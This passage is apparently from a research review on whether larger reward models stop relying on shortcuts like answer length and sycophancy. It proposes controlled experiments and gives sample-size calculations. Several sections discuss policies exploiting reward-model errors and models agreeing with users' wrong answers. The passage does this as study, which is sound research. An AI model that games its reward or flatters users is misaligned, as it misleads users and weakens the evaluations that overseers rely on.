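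Penalising long answers may remove a visible symptom of a flawed reward without making the answers more appropriate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a version of rubric training made answers 42% shorter but did not change their appropriateness. The untrained model scored 54.1 on that measure, while a policy trained on summed points scored only 25.3, even after the criteria were reweighted. Imitating the example answers that came with the same rubrics raised the score to 66.3, so the paper attributes the problem to the summing rather than the data. Its alternative combines related criteria into structured protocols before judging. With equal limits on length, this method won 83% of the decided comparisons with summed points in medicine and 79% in science.

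### Whether the gains shrink with size

Advocates of scale can point out that all these methods draw on the pretrained model. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" works as a criterion only because the judge model learned what it means in pretraining, and Sun and colleagues' ten features came from an autoencoder fitted to a model that had not been trained on preference pairs. Critics can answer that developers would not need to list the features if end-to-end training had found them. CausalRM's test with edited answers supports both points. The standard reward model started from the same pretrained network, so it had access to the information, but its training left much of it unused.

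A rubric is weaker evidence for the critics when it adds information that was missing from the labels. For example, a hospital may want its assistant to mention a local emergency number, which a reward model could not learn from any amount of pretraining or ordinary preference data. Adding that criterion to a rubric does not correct a failure of the model. The critics' case rests on criteria such as "is accurate", which any reward model should have learned.

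If larger reward models learn the right features by themselves, the gain from specifying them should shrink as the models grow. The evidence is thin, and the clearest comparison comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested two model sizes. From 2 to 9 billion parameters, the gain from RRM fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points, while the gain from CARP rose from 2.1 to 3.6. As a share of the standard model's errors, both gains grew, from 11% to 16% for RRM and from 8% to 22% for CARP. The larger standard model still beat both smaller models with RRM or CARP by more than seven points, so size helped more than either method.

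Two model sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues trained CausalRM at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, but give a standard model for comparison only at 7 billion. SteerRM's gain on hard pairs was 5.7 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and averaged 7.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but the difference could come from the model family or the training labels. These results don't show the gain disappearing with size, but they also don't include comparisons at the sizes where optimists would expect it to disappear.

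## Experiments that would settle the question

Optimists and critics agree that larger reward models often make fewer mistakes, but they disagree about whether reliance on shortcuts eventually disappears. Comparing two or three model sizes can't show where the trend ends, especially when the labels, training method or model family also changes. Settling the disagreement requires an experiment that tracks the same shortcuts across a wide range of scales and keeps everything else fixed.

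### Four possible curves

To draw such a curve, researchers can take pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, add the shortcut to the worse answer, and measure reliance as the share of pairs in which the worse answer then scores higher. Some of these errors have nothing to do with the shortcut, because almost any edit can reorder the scores of an unstable model. Researchers can estimate how often that happens by making a neutral edit of the same length instead, and subtract that rate.

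Even a perfect predictor of the annotators' choices may rely on a shortcut. Suppose annotators value the shortcut at 0.85 points, the weight on length in the earlier two-feature example. The predictor then gets a test pair wrong whenever the better answer leads by less than 0.85. If one test pair in five has such a small lead, the predictor's reliance is 20%, which we can call the annotators' level. This level is zero if annotators don't care about the shortcut. Measuring reliance from the annotators' own choices on the test pairs would give a different number, because people also make random mistakes.

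A simple formula covers the curves that fall:

R(s) = L + (R₁ − L) · s^(−γ)

Here s is scale relative to the smallest model or dataset, R₁ is reliance at that smallest scale, γ sets how fast the curve falls, and L is the level at which it ends. The table gives invented values for each hypothesis, with an annotators' level of 20%:

| Reliance | Smallest scale | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
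|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero (γ = 0.155) | 50% | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| Falls to the annotators' level (γ = 0.3) | 50% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Levels off at 35% (γ = 0.3) | 50% | 43% | 39% | 37% |
| Rises | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

Optimists who trust the labels expect one of the top two rows, while critics expect one of the others. The top two are identical over the first tenfold increase in size, so a study with a narrow range of sizes can't distinguish them.

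Published results conflict on how sycophancy changes with model size. Sycophancy rose with size in the early work that *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites, but fell in *SycoPhantasy*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, concludes that such trends depend on the setting and lists model family, preference data and evaluation design as possible confounds.

### How many test pairs and training runs

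The number of test pairs needed to tell two shares apart, p₁ and p₂, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). In *One Bias After Another*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model scored a user's wrong answer highest 24% of the time. If a much larger model did so 20% of the time, confirming the difference would take

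n = 7.85 × (0.1824 + 0.1600) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,680

or about 1,700 pairs for each model. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| Shares to tell apart | Pairs per model |
|---|---|
| 43% and 24% | 93 |
| 24% and 20% | 1,680 |
| 22% and 20% | 6,500 |
| 21% and 20% | 25,600 |

The drop from 43% to 24% between the two Qwen3 models in that study was therefore easy to detect. It is harder to tell whether the curve falls to zero or ends at the annotators' level. That takes about 3,400 pairs per group at 100 times the smallest scale but only about 590 at 1,000 times, so widening the range of scales helps more than enlarging the test set. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a factor of 144.

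Testing both models on the same pairs also reduces the number of pairs needed. If only the smaller model fails on 7% of the pairs and only the larger one fails on 3%, their overall failure rates can still be 24% and 20%, but about 490 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

These numbers describe two trained models, and another training run at the same size could give a different result. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment that pretrained BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Reliance on particular shortcuts varied substantially among models that differed only in their seeds. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 percentage points, separating averages of 24% and 20% would take about ten runs per size, even with an unlimited test set.

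### Planting shortcuts under a known reward

The most direct test uses a reward that the researchers know exactly, so that no one can dispute which answer is better. Short computer programs would suit it, because hidden tests can grade them:

1. Set the true reward of a program to 4.25 points times the share of hidden tests it passes.
2. Plant several independent shortcuts in the programs, such as a comment claiming that an expert reviewed the code, a meaningless tag in the first line, or agreement with a user's wrong guess about a bug. Vary how often each one accompanies the better program, from 60% to 90% of pairs.
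3. Have a simulated annotator label the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. In one version it cares only about the true reward. In the other it adds 0.85 points for each shortcut.
4. Train reward models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters from one family, each in a single pass over 3 million pairs. Save a copy after 3,000, 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million pairs.
5. Measure each copy's reliance on each shortcut with about 1,700 counterfactual pairs.

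If the true leads in the test pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 4.25 points, a fifth of them are below 0.85, so the annotators' level is 20% when the simulated annotator rewards a shortcut. Repeating the experiment on easy programs and on programs with subtle faults gives 16 combinations of model size, label rule and difficulty, or 80 training runs at five per combination. Ten runs of each would be safer, but the largest models are expensive.

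The three cases of label bias lead to different curves. On easy programs with an unbiased annotator, the shortcut is only correlated with quality, so reliance on it should fall to zero at every model size as pairs are added. On programs with subtle faults, a small model can't detect the faults and uses the shortcut as a proxy for quality. Its reliance should stay above the annotators' level of zero even with more pairs, but a larger model should rely on the shortcut less.

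When annotators reward the shortcut, reliance on it should end at 20% along both axes. It may rise to that level from below, because a reward model starts with no reason to score a meaningless tag highly. This could explain the earlier finding that sycophancy grows with the number of preference pairs. None of the three cases predicts that reliance will rise past the annotators' level as models grow. Such a rise would suggest that larger models improve faster at extracting the shortcut than at judging quality.

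Varying the strength of the shortcut would test the theory itself. In the two-feature model, when annotators reward a shortcut, its weight rises smoothly with how often they choose the answer that has it, from 0.41 at 60% to 0.85 at 70% and 1.39 at 80%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a more abrupt change in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a cue in the prompt was correlated with the use of a search tool. When the two occurred together in at least 80% of examples, the agents searched needlessly on mathematics problems that contained the cue. At 70% and below, the habit largely vanished. The paper does not establish whether this threshold holds for other cues and larger training runs. A similar threshold in reward models would mean that weak biases in the labels do less harm than the two-feature model implies.

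Existing studies each cover part of this design. Aouad and colleagues crossed three model sizes with up to 300,000 pairs, but a learned 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and they planted no shortcuts. Wang and colleagues covered a wider range, with up to 15 million forum votes and models of up to 72 billion parameters, but votes don't establish which reply was better. In their largest run, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs, with a brief spike in the size of the updates. An experiment that stops at 3 million pairs because the curve looks flat might therefore miss a later drop.

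Moya and colleagues plant shortcuts to test which extra training pairs best reduce reliance on them. Their measure of reliance, which is worth copying, is the average squared score difference between answers that are equally good but differ in the shortcut. If a reward model scores long answers 1 point higher on half the prompts and 1 point lower on the other half, the average difference is zero but the average square is 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes injecting bias into preference labels and measuring how far the learned reward tilts towards agreement, across various models and datasets. It aimed to predict how a policy would then drift, so it leaves the effect of model size open.

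The design's weakness is that passing tests is an unusually clear standard of quality. A good result for programs would not show that reward models correctly score honesty or tact, for which no one can write down the true reward.

### The same preference pairs on different pretrained models

If scale leads every model to the human-relevant features, reward models built on unrelated pretrained models should come to agree as they get larger, even on answers unlike their training data. To test this, researchers could take three model families at three sizes and train each model with five random seeds on the same preference pairs, leaving out one subject, such as medical advice. They could then compare how the 45 reward models rank answers on that subject and answers from a policy optimised against one of them.

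Agreement between families needs a baseline, because reward models from the same family don't agree perfectly. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen copy of Gemma 2B and the same preference data, so that only their scoring layers differed. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. That is a standard deviation of at least about 2 points, and a 2-point lead for one answer over another implies an 88% preference for it. A useful experiment would therefore test whether agreement between families approaches agreement between runs within a family.

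Eisenstein and colleagues found no such convergence among reward models built on differently seeded copies of T5, and the gap did not disappear between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. Differences between real model families are probably larger. But 3 billion parameters is small, and the result doesn't show what happens at 70 billion.

The largest existing comparison is *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, in which Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on one small preference dataset. They compared the reward models only by accuracy on RewardBench, and two models with the same accuracy could have ranked unfamiliar answers quite differently. The base model's stage of training was also a confound. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version that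 had also learned to imitate good answers scored 84.2, so the experiment has to start all model families from the same stage of training.

Christian and colleagues trained different model families on the same preference pairs, but only at 2 or 3 billion parameters, and they tested them only on one-word answers. They call scaling laws for model size and preference data a key direction for future work.

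Agreement alone wouldn't prove the optimists right, because models can converge on the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. If they chose independently and at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Matches were more common when the models were individually accurate, and when they came from one developer or shared an architecture. The unfamiliar answers in the experiment should therefore include many with a known correct ranking, and agreement on a wrong ranking would count against the optimists.

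### Editing a concept inside the reward model

Counterfactual pairs show whether a reward model's scores respond to a feature. When a score doesn't respond, the pairs can't show whether the model lacks the feature or has it but doesn't use it. Editing the hidden state can distinguish these cases, which matters because scale would have to fix a different fault in each.

When the concept is truth, the researchers first write pairs of answers that differ only in whether their claim is true. They fit a readout to the hidden states and measure its AUC on new claims to test whether truth is available in them. They then shift a true answer's hidden state along the readout's direction by the average distance between true and false answers. The text stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the shift.

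Suppose that changing the text from true to false lowers the reward model's score by 1.2 points, and that editing only the readout's direction in the activations lowers it by 0.9. About three quarters of the effect then runs through that direction. If the readout's AUC is 0.95 but the edit lowers the score by only 0.1, the model represents truth but barely uses it in scoring. If the AUC is close to 0.5, a simple readout can't find truth in the representation, and more preference pairs will help only if training changes that representation.

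Repeating this at each size gives two curves, one for availability and one for use. Optimists expect use to rise along with availability, while critics expect use to lag behind as availability rises. The researchers should also measure availability in the pretrained model before preference training, in case that training creates or destroys the feature.

Edits are easy to overdo. *One Bias After Another* added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models gave high confidence the best score when they were right. For the larger Qwen3 model, the rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.18. Removing the directions that represent stated confidence raised it to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much cut it to 0.01. For Skywork's Llama model, even the standard removal was too strong, and lowered the correlation from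 0.35 to 0.13. Experiments should therefore vary the strength of the edit and use a random direction of the same length as a control.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that answers exploiting sycophancy and answers exploiting length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal space. A detector trained on one also worked on the other. An edit meant for sycophancy may therefore change how the model treats length, so the researchers have to measure both after every edit.

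Most existing edits to reward models target shortcuts. *One Bias After Another* removes directions from the last hidden state, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies the idea to five properties of style, including the number of characters and paragraphs. The method in *BIASREDUCER* picks which of several predefined attributes to edit for each new dataset. These studies show that a shortcut affects the score. The missing test would edit a human-relevant feature and measure how the effect on the score changes with model size.

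### Relabelling with more time and better tools

A reward model may rely on a shortcut because annotators favored it, or because the model learned it in training even though they didn't. To separate these causes, researchers could relabel a random sample of 10,000 existing pairs. Three people would judge each pair without seeing the original label, with search tools, a way to run code and no time limit. At ten minutes per judgement, this would take 5,000 hours. The researchers would then train two copies of the same reward model, one on the old labels and one on the new.

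Suppose a reward model's reliance is 30% when it is trained on quick labels and 14% when it is trained on careful ones, while the annotators' own levels are 20% and 5%. The model exceeds its labels by 10 points in the first case and 9 in the second, so careful labelling has removed most of the annotators' bias and almost none of the model's own. If a model ten times larger exceeds its labels by only 3 points in the same experiment, scale is reducing the model's own bias. Researchers who looked only at the fall in reliance from 30% to 14% might wrongly conclude that the labels explained all of it.

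*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a small version of the relabelling step. Its method flags training pairs that push a reward model towards a bias. Without knowing the original labels, annotators judged 100 pairs flagged for length bias and 100 random pairs from a dialogue dataset collected by Anthropic. They found 47 mislabelled pairs among the flagged ones and 13 among the random ones. The random sample is small enough to be consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Some of the annotators were the researchers themselves.

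The annotators' level may also depend on how much the answers differ in length. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that people favoured longer answers when the difference was moderate and shorter ones when it was large, although neither preference was strong. Researchers should therefore measure the level separately for different gaps in length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for labels that shift with the annotator's state while working. Assigning pairs to annotators and working hours at random would keep such shifts from correlating with a shortcut.

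Language models would be cheaper annotators, but written instructions don't guarantee careful labels. In an experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. When the researchers fitted a weighted sum of rubric items to the model's preferences, sycophancy received a positive weight. They could correct this by forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviour, but only because their rubric already included sycophancy.

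### Enlarging the reward model and the policy together

Developers usually improve the reward model and the policy together, so the most realistic test is to enlarge both. At each of four sizes, researchers would train a reward model and a policy of matching size, pause policy training at five fixed KL distances from the starting policy, and have people compare the answers with the starting policy's. They should also train some pairs of unequal size to see which model causes any change.

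People would judge each comparison without knowing which answer came from the optimised policy. Detecting that they prefer the policy's answer 55% of the time rather than 50% takes about 780 comparisons, so 20 stopping points need about 15,600. That is affordable, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses 16,038 crowdsourced preference labels to build its tests.

The judges should also see several answers from the same policy together, so that they notice repetition like the shared opening line that the gold judge missed in the creative-writing experiments.

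If scale and pretraining remove the mismatch, human ratings should peak farther from the starting policy as the policy and reward model grow, or not peak at all within the range tested. If the peak stays at the same distance, that would support the weaker claim that larger models give better answers but developers still need to stop training before ratings fall. If the peak moves closer, policies are getting better at exploiting the reward models' errors faster than those errors are shrinking.

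Raychev and colleagues came closest to this, but a learned model supplied their final ratings. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and policy training as natural next steps. No published study appears to combine the two over a wide range of sizes.

Researchers can also run a check that takes less compute, before training begins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting policy's highest-scoring answers, so the check is to measure that overrepresentation. If it predicts drift for small policies but not for large ones, then larger policies are producing answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

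### What could make the results misleading

A panel of language-model judges is a tempting substitute for people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten such judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for correlated votes turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

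In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges also gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An experiment that enlarges the reward model until it resembles the judge could show an improvement for this reason alone, so people need to check a random sample of the verdicts at every size, especially the largest.

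Leaked benchmarks would also favour large models. A model that memorised the answers to public exam questions during pretraining is less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, so it looks less sycophantic than it would on new questions. Larger models may memorise more, which would mimic the curve that falls to zero. Researchers can avoid this by writing new questions, or by inventing a tag after the models have been pretrained. Comparing sycophancy on public questions and on new ones of equal difficulty would show how much leakage matters.

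Tests for known shortcuts miss unknown ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava) searches for these by having a language model propose surface patterns as small pieces of code. It keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate parts of the data, then removes each one from real examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. On one language task, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, no pattern passed the removal test, so a correlation in the data is not enough to show reliance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. From 50 pairs of answers scored by a 7-billion-parameter model, it identified six likely shortcuts, including prestigious-sounding language and precise figures for uncertainty.

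The first team can't prove that its search found every shortcut, but a second team could test the search by planting ten without telling the first team what they are. If the first team finds only six, its search probably also misses a good share of the natural shortcuts.

Researchers also need to agree on which features count as shortcuts before they see any results. A falling weight on length, for example, isn't always an improvement, because length carries some real information. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows one way to settle such questions in advance. The paper collects about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details and labels each pair by whether the difference should change the answer, following a written policy developed with domain experts. A person's sex may matter to a medical question but not to a tax question. A similar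 policy for reward features would sort them into those that should matter, those that should not, and those that people dispute, such as the choice between freedom and love. The disputed features should have their own curves, because neither view predicts where those curves should end.

The thresholds in the table assume that the researchers fix them before training:

| Experiment | Result that would count against optimists | Result that would count against critics | Nearest study and its gap |
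|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcuts, known reward | Reliance stays 4 or more points above the annotators' level at 72 billion parameters and 3 million pairs | Reliance reaches the annotators' level for every planted shortcut, including agreement with the user | Aouad and colleagues: a learned model wrote the labels, and there were no planted shortcuts |
| Same pairs, different pretrained families | The largest models rank unfamiliar answers differently, or share the same wrong ranking | Families agree as closely as runs of one family do, and the shared ranking is right | Christian and colleagues: 2 to 3 billion parameters and one-word answers |
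| Edits of a concept | Truth becomes easier to read with size, but editing it barely moves the score | The edit accounts for most of the effect of changing the text, and more so as models grow | *One Bias After Another*: edits of shortcuts, in the last hidden state only |
| Careful relabelling | Reliance above the careful annotators' level does not shrink with size | Reliance falls to the careful annotators' level at large sizes | *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*: 100 random pairs, with the researchers among the annotators |
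| Reward model and policy enlarged together | Human ratings peak closer to the starting policy as both grow | The peak moves outward or disappears | Raychev and colleagues: a learned gold judge and one run per setting |
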